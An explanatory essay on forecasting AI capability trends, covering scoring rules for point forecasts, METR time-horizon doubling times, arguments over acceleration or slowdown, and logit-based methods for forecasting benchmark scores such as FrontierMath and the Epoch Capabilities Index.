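The best number to report depends on how the forecast will be scored. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Tilmann Gneiting argues that whoever asks for a point forecast should announce in advance either the scoring rule or the desired quantity, such as the mean. The mean is the best forecast under squared error, because a few very large misses dominate the total and moving the forecast towards the high tail reduces them. The median is best under absolute error. Raising the forecast by a minute adds a minute of error for every outcome below it and removes a minute for every outcome above it, so the expected error is lowest where the outcome is equally likely to fall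 on either side.

Absolute percentage error, which businesses often use, divides the size of the error by the outcome. A forecast of 10 hours is wrong by 100% if the outcome is 5 hours but by only 50% if the outcome is 20. A forecast that is too low can never be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. Gneiting notes that this measure "tends to support severe underforecasts".

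*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and machine-learning practitioners, gives the best number to report under absolute percentage error as the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome's probability density is divided by the outcome. For a log-normal distribution, this reweighting moves the bell curve down by its variance, s², on the logarithmic scale. The new median is the original median times e^(−s²), which is also the original distribution's mode. Some people divide the error by the forecast instead of the outcome, which moves the curve up by s².

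| Scoring rule | Best number when the median is 10 hours |
|---|---|
| Squared error in hours | 12.7 hours |
| Absolute error in hours | 10 hours |
| Squared or absolute error in doublings | 10 hours |
| Absolute error as a percentage of the outcome | 6.2 hours |
| Absolute error as a percentage of the forecast | 16.2 hours |

Percentage error can even make the last-value forecast look better than the median forecast. Suppose the latest value is 5 hours, the quantity should double once before resolution, and the spread is again one doubling. The median forecast of 10 hours has an expected percentage error of 65%, while the last-value forecast of 5 hours has 53%. The lowest possible expected error is 51%, from a forecast of 6.2 hours. Someone comparing them by percentage error could conclude that it is better to ignore growth, even though the outcome has an 84% chance of being above 5 hours.

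Measuring errors in doublings avoids this problem because it treats a forecast of half the outcome and a forecast of twice the outcome as equally bad. The median is also the easiest number to produce, since it comes directly from the growth-rate calculation, while the mean and the mode require an estimate of the spread. Farmer and Lafond chose the median for this reason. They add that the mean grows without limit at very long gaps, because uncertainty about the growth rate makes extremely high outcomes more likely. The spread matters at much shorter gaps too. For a forecast of METR's horizon one year ahead, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 doublings, which makes the mean 1.8 times the median.

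The mean is still the right number for some purposes. The expected total of several companies' revenues is the sum of their means. Medians don't add up this way, so a planner who adds median forecasts will usually get a total that is too low. The median is the number to report unless the question is about the mean or the scoring method favors it.

### Four sources of a miss

The error in doublings of a growth-rate forecast can be split into four parts, which add up exactly to the total. With every value expressed as a base-2 logarithm, they are:

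- **Starting value:** the true value at the start minus the value the forecaster used.
- **Growth rate:** the gap times the difference between the true and the assumed growth rate.
- **Measurement:** the published outcome minus the true outcome.
- **Chance:** the true outcome minus the point that steady growth at the true rate would have reached from the true start.

Farmer and Lafond attribute forecast errors only to the estimated growth rate and chance, because they treat recorded costs as correct. Time horizons are themselves estimates, so measurement error can affect both the value a forecast starts from and the value it is later compared with.

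The error in a forecast's starting value can come from a revision to the published figure. In December 2025, METR's published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, and re-estimating it with the new set of tasks raised it to 320 minutes. A forecaster who kept using the December figure would have added 0.15 doublings to the error.

Uncertainty about the growth rate causes little error at first, but that error, measured in doublings, increases in proportion to the time between the last observation and the forecast date. METR's margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Over 73 days, the two ends of that range give 0.68 and 0.45 doublings, a minor difference. Over a year they give 3.4 and 2.3, and the faster rate leads to a forecast more than twice as high.

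The measurement part can be as large as a whole doubling for the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that the choice of tasks alone often leaves the time horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If METR had used only the tasks it keeps private, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 would have been 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes, a difference of 0.74 doublings. The model did especially well on a handful of public optimisation tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and METR saw no sign of cheating.

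Failures on easy tasks can also distort the result. METR replaced every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record had improved, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. METR's curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Replacing those failures with successes makes the curve steeper.

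An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't make the forecast less accurate, because it changes the starting value and the outcome by the same proportion. A change made between the two dates can affect accuracy. On 3 March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The hindcast uses a starting value of 320 minutes from before the correction and an outcome of 11 hours 59 minutes from after it. Without the correction, the outcome and every February error in the table would have been up to 0.32 doublings higher.

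Random movements grow with the square root of the time between the last observation and the forecast date. In METR's series, they amount to about 0.6 doublings over 73 days and 1.35 over a year, although part of this must be measurement noise, since the estimate comes from published time horizons.

A forecaster can't tell from a single miss how much of it came from the growth rate, measurement error or chance. The regression forecast for February, started from the newest value, was too low by 0.62 doublings. If the true doubling time was 88.6 days, the error in the growth rate explains 0.28 of that. If the published values were also correct, the other 0.34 was chance, and Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat better than its release date would suggest. But if its true horizon was the 7 hours 11 minutes from the private tasks, measurement error contributed 0.74 and chance −0.39, and the model was a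 little worse than its release date would suggest.

A set of forecasts with different gaps is more informative than a single forecast. If the forecasts cover separate periods, chance errors vary in sign and tend to average out. An outdated starting value shifts every forecast by a similar amount, whatever the gap. If the errors keep the same sign and grow in proportion to the gap, the assumed growth rate is probably the cause.

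## Which growth rate should be extended when the trend may have changed?

A forecaster can usually get several growth rates from the same history. In a one-year forecast, the choice between them can matter more than any other choice in the calculation. For example, a time horizon of 5 hours grows to about 16 hours in twelve months if it doubles every seven months, and to 40 hours if it doubles every four.

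In January 2026 METR calculated three doubling times for the 50% horizon, changing only the start year of the data. The table extends each from a horizon of 5 hours on 14 January.

| History used | Doubling time | Forecast for 20 November 2026 | Forecast for 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196.5 days | 15 hours | 17 hours |
| 2023 onward | 130.8 days | 26 hours | 32 hours |
| 2024 onward | 88.6 days | 57 hours | 78 hours |

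The December forecasts differ by a factor of 4.5. Doubts about the human completion times used to calculate the horizon matter much less here, although ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, who finish sooner, the measured times for long tasks are too short and the true growth is faster than measured.

### Cotra's forecast of January 2026

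Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecast on 14 January, two weeks before METR published those three rates. The longest 50% horizon was then about 5 hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and extending that trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, but she thought the evidence was ambiguous, so she raised her median only to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40.

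Reaching 15 hours in the 351 days to 31 December implies a doubling time of 221 days, reaching 24 hours implies 155 days, and reaching 40 hours implies 117 days. Her range runs from the old seven-month trend to a doubling time of just under four months. It covers the disagreement about the growth rate but allows little for chance. Farmer and Lafond's formula gave a standard deviation of about 1.6 doublings for a forecast one year ahead. With that spread, a forecast with a median of 24 hours would have 20th and 80th percentiles of roughly 9 and 61 hours.

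About a month later METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6. The first figure was about 14.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR corrected it to 12 in March. Cotra didn't take the number literally, because its margin of error was so wide. She was more impressed by the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that were estimated to take more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On 5 March she wrote that her median was no longer very plausible, and that she would guess over 100 hours by the end of the year if METR could still measure it.

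The current record is the work week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the January median was already 0.7 doublings too low on 20 November, and the record had reached Cotra's 80th percentile. Six more weeks of growth at METR's latest rate would raise the record to about 52 hours, leaving the January forecast about one doubling too low and the March guess about one doubling too high.

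The March guess probably went wrong because of its starting value. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in early February gives about 74 hours by 20 November, nearly twice the reported figure. Claude Opus 4.6 had just produced a large jump, so extending a fast growth rate from that point was likely to overshoot. METR also changed its tasks in November, which may explain part of the difference.

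Of the three rates in the table, the long-run rate gave the worst forecast, 1.4 doublings below the 40-hour value for 20 November. The forecast from the rate since 2023 was 0.6 doublings too low, and the forecast from the rate since 2024 was 0.5 doublings too high.

### Long and short histories

A long history averages out more noise, but if the growth rate has changed, it also includes years that no longer apply. The trade-off has a fairly simple form. Suppose the rate changed by δ doublings a year, k years ago, and the forecaster also has m years of data from before the change. As before, σ is the size of the random yearly movements. An estimate from the new data alone has an expected squared error of

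σ²/k,

while an estimate from all the data has

σ²/(k + m) + (δm/(k + m))².

The last term is the bias from the old years. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the forecaster should drop the old data when

δ² > σ²(1/k + 1/m).

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the measured difference between the old and new growth rates. So the old data should be dropped once the true change in growth rate is larger than that standard error.

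To apply this roughly to METR's series, suppose it doubled every seven months for five years, then every four months from the start of 2024. That is an increase of 1.29 doublings a year, and the series has random movements of about 1.35. The table gives the typical error in the estimated growth rate, in doublings a year, for each of the two estimates and for their simple average.

| Date of the forecast | New data only | All data | Average of the two |
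|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.99 |
| January 2026 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| December 2026 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

One year after the trend changed, the full history would still have been a better guide than the new data alone. By January 2026 the new data alone was the better guide, but only slightly, so Cotra was right to call the evidence ambiguous.

The average does best in every row, which complicates a lesson Todd draws from his own record. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the two trends. Growth stayed on the faster trend, so these forecasts were too slow. But averaging is still sensible when both trends are plausible, because it makes a very large miss less likely, even though it will moderately underestimate growth if the faster trend continues.

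Giving the old and recent growth rates equal weight makes sense only while both trends seem equally likely. Each new record that fits the faster trend should shift the weight towards it. Any average of the two also can't exceed the recent rate, so it leaves out further acceleration, which Todd says he underweighted too. He writes that he had corrected his forecasts by the end of 2025.

Forecasters who average two trends should average the growth rates, not the doubling times. Doubling every seven months is 1.71 doublings a year, and doubling every four months is 3. At the average of 2.36 doublings a year, 5 hours grows to 26 hours after a year, which is close to Cotra's median. Averaging the doubling times instead gives 5.5 months, and 5 hours then grows to only 23 hours.

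### A jump or a faster trend?

In a short history, a single jump can also look like a higher growth rate. In August 2025, Greenblatt thought that year's fast growth might be a one-time bump from OpenAI's release of o3 in April, with growth close to the historical average afterwards.

In METR's January 2026 series, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on whether the period includes the jump to o3. The record horizon doubled every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, but every 158 days if the period starts at o3, just after the jump. At the end of 2025, a forecaster could therefore reasonably have treated the jump as a one-time bump. Claude Opus 4.6 then brought the doubling time since o3 down to 115 days. With a second jump of similar size within ten months, it makes more sense to treat jumps as part of the trend.

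The uneven scale that Fithian describes doesn't explain the faster growth. On that scale, the range from 2 to 30 minutes is easy to cross, so models crossing it would seem to improve faster than they really did. But models crossed most of that range during the earlier, slower period. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to o1's 38 minutes took 632 days, or 184 days per doubling. Going from 38 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, a harder range, took 354 days, or 115 days per doubling. Measured by difficulty for AI, progress therefore sped up more than horizon growth did.

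### Successive estimates of the doubling time

Forecasters have shortened their estimates of the doubling time repeatedly since March 2025.

| Published | Source | Data covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | long run; 2024; 2025 | 210; 185; 135 days |
| January 2026, older tasks | METR | since 2019; 2023; 2024 | 196; 165; 109 days |
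| January 2026, newer tasks | METR | since 2019; 2023; 2024 | 196; 131; 89 days |
| November 2026 | METR, as reported by Faisal | latest update | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

Within each study, more recent data give a shorter doubling time. However, the two January rows cover the same periods, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 still fell by a fifth between them, after METR changed its tasks, model selection and testing software. The November figure also comes from a new set of tasks, so the gap between it and January's 89 days is not good evidence of a slowdown.

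Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, but expected about 170 days over the following two years and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. Starting from METR's later revision of GPT-5's August 2025 horizon, a doubling every 170 days gives about 24 hours by 20 November 2026, which is 0.7 doublings below a work week. At METR's latest rate, the two-week horizon would arrive in March 2027.

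Two other groups have estimated the change in pace without giving a doubling time for the horizon. Todd cites an analysis by Epoch AI that found faster progress in AI capabilities from 2024. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimate that AI itself now speeds up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate.

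### The case for slower growth

Every exponential trend in the physical world eventually ends, and several researchers have argued that this one may end soon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to 15 leading models in METR's older series. The fit places the inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared.

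A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it reaches its inflection point. The older series had o3 at 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 at 109 minutes in July, so the fitted ceiling was probably about twice that, between three and four hours. METR had already published a higher horizon in December 2025, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but the fit stopped at a model from November. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 reached down to 110 minutes, so its result didn't rule out the fitted ceiling. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which came eleven days after the date on the preprint, made a ceiling that low very hard to defend.

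The logistic curve fitted the past so well largely because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. They minimised squared errors in the horizon rather than its logarithm, so the few largest values dominated. By that measure, the logistic curve had an error of 27 and METR's exponential had an error of 340. But METR had fitted its curve to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable.

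Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies the ability of the basic language model by the gain from training it to reason step by step, and gives each its own logistic curve. They prove that a product of such curves, staggered in time, can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. On this view, the steady trend comes from a series of breakthroughs and ends when they stop. The fit put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. A logistic curve's percentage growth falls to half its initial rate by its inflection point and keeps falling, so growth should have been slowing visibly by November. METR's latest doubling time shows no such slowdown. Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a warning that forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast, and the warning still applies to any extrapolation over several years.

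Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, base their argument on computing power. In their model, the horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power too, and new ideas may get harder to find as the field advances. If experiments grow at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a proportional rate. The horizon and computing power both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which leads to

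growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of research computing power,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth of computing power would therefore halve the growth of the horizon.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms within each family are nearly the same, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points, though the trend flattened somewhat at the top. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive.

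They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computing power grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years.

The slowdown they predict isn't due yet, so nobody can check it. But one of their assumptions has already failed, because the horizon didn't keep growing at a constant rate. A month of work is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings above 40 hours. The horizon would reach a month in mid-2027 at METR's latest rate, and by early 2028 even at the old seven-month rate. The milestone they delay to 2033 may therefore come before the slowdown starts.

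Growth in the horizon may also have become less closely tied to growth in computing power. The two grew at nearly the same rate in the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, and METR's latest doubling time for the horizon is only about half as long. However, global capacity is only a rough measure of research computing power, since laboratories also use chips to serve customers.

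*METR Time Horizons* suggests that the horizon could grow faster than computing power because the laboratories found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, could improve capabilities with a fraction of the total training compute. The same post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which hasn't happened so far.

The evidence for slower growth is stronger for work that can't be scored automatically. Naam reports that the horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November evaluations, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Forecasters of real work should therefore not use METR's growth rate. For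 forecasts of METR's own number, this evidence matters mainly if METR adds many more tasks that can't be scored automatically.

### Why an eventual limit says little about next year

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that growth must flatten eventually, but objects to concluding from this that it is flattening now. Its examples include official solar power projections, which showed installations levelling off year after year while installations kept growing, and United Nations projections, which repeatedly showed the decline in birth rates slowing before it did.

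For a process that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its usual mathematical form, a trend that has lasted t years has a chance of

s/(t + s)

of ending within the next s years. With seven years of rapid AI progress since 2019, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

Under Lindy's law, the chance of a change depends heavily on which trend the forecaster has in mind. General AI progress since 2019 has a one-in-eight chance of ending within a year. The faster growth of the time horizon dates only from about the start of 2024, so it has about a one-in-four chance of changing within a year, and about a 4% chance over the six weeks from 20 November to 31 December. Lindy's law also doesn't give the direction of the change. The time-horizon trend that began in 2019 got steeper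 after about five years.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence of a further upward change is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the main finding, which is that capabilities at Anthropic, measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as before, and that AI is probably the main reason they are still improving at that speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

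The public chart also fits a milder interpretation. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws it as a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. As with o3, part of the apparent acceleration may be a one-time gain. METR's assessment counts against a jump alone, and dprkay's version still requires faster growth after the jump.

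This finding surprised even forecasters who had modelled the process in detail. Lifland and colleagues report that less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. They all now expect an AI that could replace a laboratory's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

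Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires AI to make researchers roughly ten times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the productivity boost has to keep growing to maintain the new speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the METR report rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power for experiments would block any speed-up, but he still finds it plausible that computing power will become the bottleneck a bit later.

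Predictions of acceleration have failed before. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that a huge expansion of reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that.

METR's finding about Anthropic is also hard to see in the time horizon. A doubling of speed since October 2025 should have roughly halved the doubling time, but METR's latest figure of 110 days (3.6 months) lies between its January estimates for 2023 onward and 2024 onward. The time horizon follows public models from every laboratory, while METR's assessment also included Anthropic's internal models. A forecaster who cut the doubling time to 1.8 months to account for the speed-up would probably be counting much of the same acceleration twice. That cut would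 make a one-year forecast ten times higher.

### When a known cause should change the forecast

A forecaster has good reason to depart from the fitted growth rate if something will change growth before the forecast resolves, the data don't already include its effect, and the forecaster can estimate the size of that effect from evidence other than the trend. Epidemics often meet these conditions. An epidemiologist who knows how many people can still catch a disease can predict the slowdown while cases are still growing exponentially.

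The arguments about AI only partly meet these conditions. The plateau paper estimated its ceiling from the same few horizons that the ceiling was supposed to predict. The case for a slowdown in computing power rests on independent evidence, OpenAI's spending plans, but the slowdown would affect only forecasts that reach beyond about 2028. AI is already contributing to research, but much of that effect is probably included in METR's latest growth rate, so only further acceleration would justify a higher rate.

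The length of the forecast gap matters even more here than it does for an error in the growth rate. If growth changes gradually, by a doublings per year each year, then over a gap of g years it adds or removes

½ × a × g²

doublings. Suppose the horizon now doubles 3.3 times a year and AI research raises this steadily by half over the next twelve months. The effect is 0.83 doublings after a year, which makes the outcome 78% higher. After three months it is only 0.05 doublings, or 4%, while random movements over the same period amount to about 0.7. For a question that resolves within three months, the fitted rate is good enough unless something abrupt is about to happen.

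For longer gaps, the forecaster should scale the adjustment by the probability of the cause. Someone who gives this acceleration a 40% chance and an equally large slowdown a 20% chance should multiply the 20-point difference by 0.83 doublings and add the result, about 0.17 doublings. That raises a forecast for one year ahead by 12%, compared with 78% if the acceleration were certain.

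## How should a score that cannot exceed 100% be forecast?

A growth rate stops being useful for forecasting a benchmark score once the score is well above zero. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2.0% to 40.7% in 2025, doubling every 2.8 months on average. At that rate it would have passed 100% in April 2026. A straight line adds 38.7 points every year and would pass 100% in July 2027. Straight lines also do badly at the bottom of the scale, where a score that has just risen from 1% to 2% may well soon reach 10%.

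Real scores tend to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, offer an explanation. Suppose a model has to write T tokens (fragments of words) to answer a question, and gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is the part of its prediction error that more training can remove. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is e^(−LT). L falls as a power of the computing power C used for training, L = A × C^(−α), so

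accuracy = e^(−A × T × C^(−α)).

The score follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of C. Laboratories have multiplied their computing power by a fairly steady factor each year, so the logarithm of C rises in a roughly straight line over time, and the score follows an S-curve over time too.

### Measuring progress in logits

The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of its odds:

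logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% has even odds, so its logit is 0. A score of 20% has a logit of −1.39, and a score of 80% has a logit of +1.39. The logit has no upper or lower limit, and the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, is a straight line on this scale.

| Change in score | Rise in percentage points | Rise in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
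| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 40% to 80% | 40 | 1.79 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

Going from 2% to 4% is therefore nearly as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and over three times as big as going from 10% to 12%. Todd says his earlier forecasts were too low partly because he didn't fully appreciate this. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but the best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

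At low scores the logit behaves almost like an ordinary logarithm, so each doubling of the score adds about 0.7 to the logit. Near the top, each halving of the failure rate adds about 0.7. In between, a doubling no longer adds a fixed amount. Going from 40% to 80% adds two and a half times as much to the logit as going from 2% to 4%.

### Fitting an S-curve to one benchmark

The simplest method uses only the benchmark's own past scores:

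1. List every score that was a record when the model came out, with the release date.
2. Rescale the scores if the test's real range isn't 0 to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, for example, guessing earns 25%, so 25% should count as zero.
3. Convert each score to a logit.
4. Fit a straight line to the logits and extend it to the resolution date.
5. Convert the resulting logit x back into a score with 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

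FrontierMath's scores of 2.0% and 40.7% have logits of −3.89 and −0.38, a rise of 3.52 in a year. Another year at the same pace would bring the logit to 3.14, which is a score of 96%. The table compares this forecast with other ways of extending the same two scores.

| Method | September 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 41% | 41% |
| Constant growth rate | 390% | 828% |
| Straight line | 70% | 79% |
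| Gompertz S-curve | 74% | 81% |
| Logistic S-curve | 91% | 96% |
| Actual best score | 94% | not yet known |

Fogelson and colleagues' formula produces a Gompertz curve, which rises abruptly from zero and approaches 100% slowly. Measured in logits, it climbs 2.9 times as fast at a score of 2% as at 50%. If scores follow a Gompertz curve, a straight line fitted to the logits of low scores will therefore predict later scores that are too high.

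The logistic curve was much more accurate here, but I would count this as only one good result. Epoch AI corrected many FrontierMath problems in June 2026, which raised the scores, and a line through only two points is sensitive to chance variation in either one. A forecaster whose benchmark is still in single digits should try both curves and treat the difference between their forecasts as part of the uncertainty.

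### Forecasting general ability first

New benchmarks often have too few record scores to fit a curve. The second method also uses scores from other benchmarks, assuming that one underlying ability drives the scores on all of them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of this kind. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, so that a model of ability E has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (E − D))),

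where D is the ability needed to score 50% and s is how steeply the score rises around that point. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and the curves together from all the available scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, with no maximum.

To forecast a benchmark score, the forecaster fits a straight line to the record ECI values, extends it to the resolution date, and uses the benchmark's curve to convert the result into a score. The line should use only record-holding models, but the curve can also use weaker models, since they show how ability translates into a score. This helps when only two or three models have held the record.

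The weak point is assuming that a model has a single ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. A forecast based on the overall figure would be too low for a mathematics test and too high for a programming test.

### Forecasting computing power first

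A forecaster can also predict the score from training compute. To do this, the forecaster extends the trend in compute to the resolution date, fits an S-curve to past scores against the logarithm of compute, and reads off the score for the forecast amount. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) fitted logistic curves of this kind to scores on two large collections of test questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU.

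*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) follows Owen in using "scaled" compute as an input. Scaled compute is the smallest amount of compute that could have produced an equally good model. Developers often train a small model on far more data than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run, and using scaled compute makes these models comparable with the rest.

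This method makes most sense when the forecaster knows something about future computing power, such as that a data centre has been delayed. Otherwise it adds a second forecast but little new information. Laboratories no longer disclose training compute for most of their best models. A curve fitted within one family of models also leaves out improvements in algorithms, so it will underestimate the scores of later families.

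### Hindcasts of the three methods

According to Pimpale and colleagues' summary, Owen found in hindcasts that computing power predicts the combined score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on its individual tasks. This may be because each task has quirks that average out over a large collection. The result is a reason to be more confident in forecasts for a broad benchmark than for a narrow one.

Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods, using 38 language models and six benchmarks of mathematics, science, reasoning and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted it to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. The final comparison included only models that set a record.

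Two of the routes used Elo ratings as an intermediate step, which the website Chatbot Arena calculates from users' choices between pairs of answers. Two others used the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
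|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting through an ability scale helped when the forecast started from the release date, which is useful because that is the only input everybody knows. The error of 19.7 is probably due to chance, since there were very few record-setting models to test on.

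Pimpale and colleagues also measured how well the ability scales predict a score when the model's ability is already known. The error was still 6.8 points for the first principal component and 8.0 for Elo. The comparison is rough because those figures cover all the models, not only the record-holders. But they suggest that much of the 8.2-point error came from converting ability into a score, and would have remained even with a perfect forecast of ability.

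These errors are weak evidence of how accurate a year-ahead forecast would be, since some of the test periods lasted only two months. None of the six routes was a last-value forecast, so the test doesn't measure how much any of them improved on repeating the latest score.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast further ahead, publishing their predictions for January 2026 almost a year in advance. They used release date and Elo to predict that the best available AI agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025 and solved 32 of 39 Cybench tasks, or 82%. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was therefore 0.5 logits too high, and the Cybench forecast was 0.9 logits too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method would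 be too cautious because it ignored the new models that reason at length before answering. That fits the Cybench result but not the SWE-bench Verified one.

### Cotra's ECI forecast for 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecasts, which she published on Planned Obsolescence, include a clear example of the ability method. The top ECI was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it had been growing by 15.5 points a year. There were 351 days left in 2026, so

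154 + 15.5 × 351/365 = 168.9,

and her median was 169.

She appears to have counted from the day of the forecast, although Gemini 3 Pro had come out on 18 November. Counting from its release adds 57 days of growth, or 2.4 points, which raises the forecast to about 171. The starting value was also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a range of 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as five months of growth.

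The record stood at 174 on 12 November 2026, five points above her forecast with seven weeks left. A last-value forecast would have been 20 points too low, so using a trend, even a slightly slow one, removed three-quarters of the error. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, her index forecast was about one doubling too low, much like her forecast for the time horizon.

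The same conversion shows that her two forecasts were not quite consistent. A rise of 15 points is three doublings, which would take the time horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 39 hours, but she predicted 24 hours. The conversion is too rough to show which forecast she should have changed, but checking one forecast against another takes little effort, and a disagreement this large is a reason to re-examine both.

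Cotra used a curve relating ECI to scores on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, the main set of problems below the research-level Tier 4. An ECI of 169 corresponded to a score of about 85%, which she lowered to "maybe 80%" because she expected progress to slow near the top.

The top FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September, when the top ECI was still around 166. The curve had predicted only 85% at an ECI of 169, so it was further off than the ability forecast. GPT-6 Astra's unusual strength in mathematics and the correction of faulty problems partly explain the error, since Cotra had to use a curve fitted to the uncorrected problem set.

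Her reduction from 85% to 80% made the forecast worse, and her reason for it seems mistaken to me. The S-curve already flattens near 100%, so lowering its result counts the same slowdown twice. A lower number is easier to justify if someone asks for the mean. With an uncertainty of one logit either way, a median of 85% corresponds to a mean of about 81%, because the score has more room to fall than to rise.

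### A second test of the index

Later in 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ECI scores of the 13 reasoning models that had set records on the index since September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year. Epoch AI used data as of 1 September 2026, and the newest of those models was Claude Fable 5, from June.

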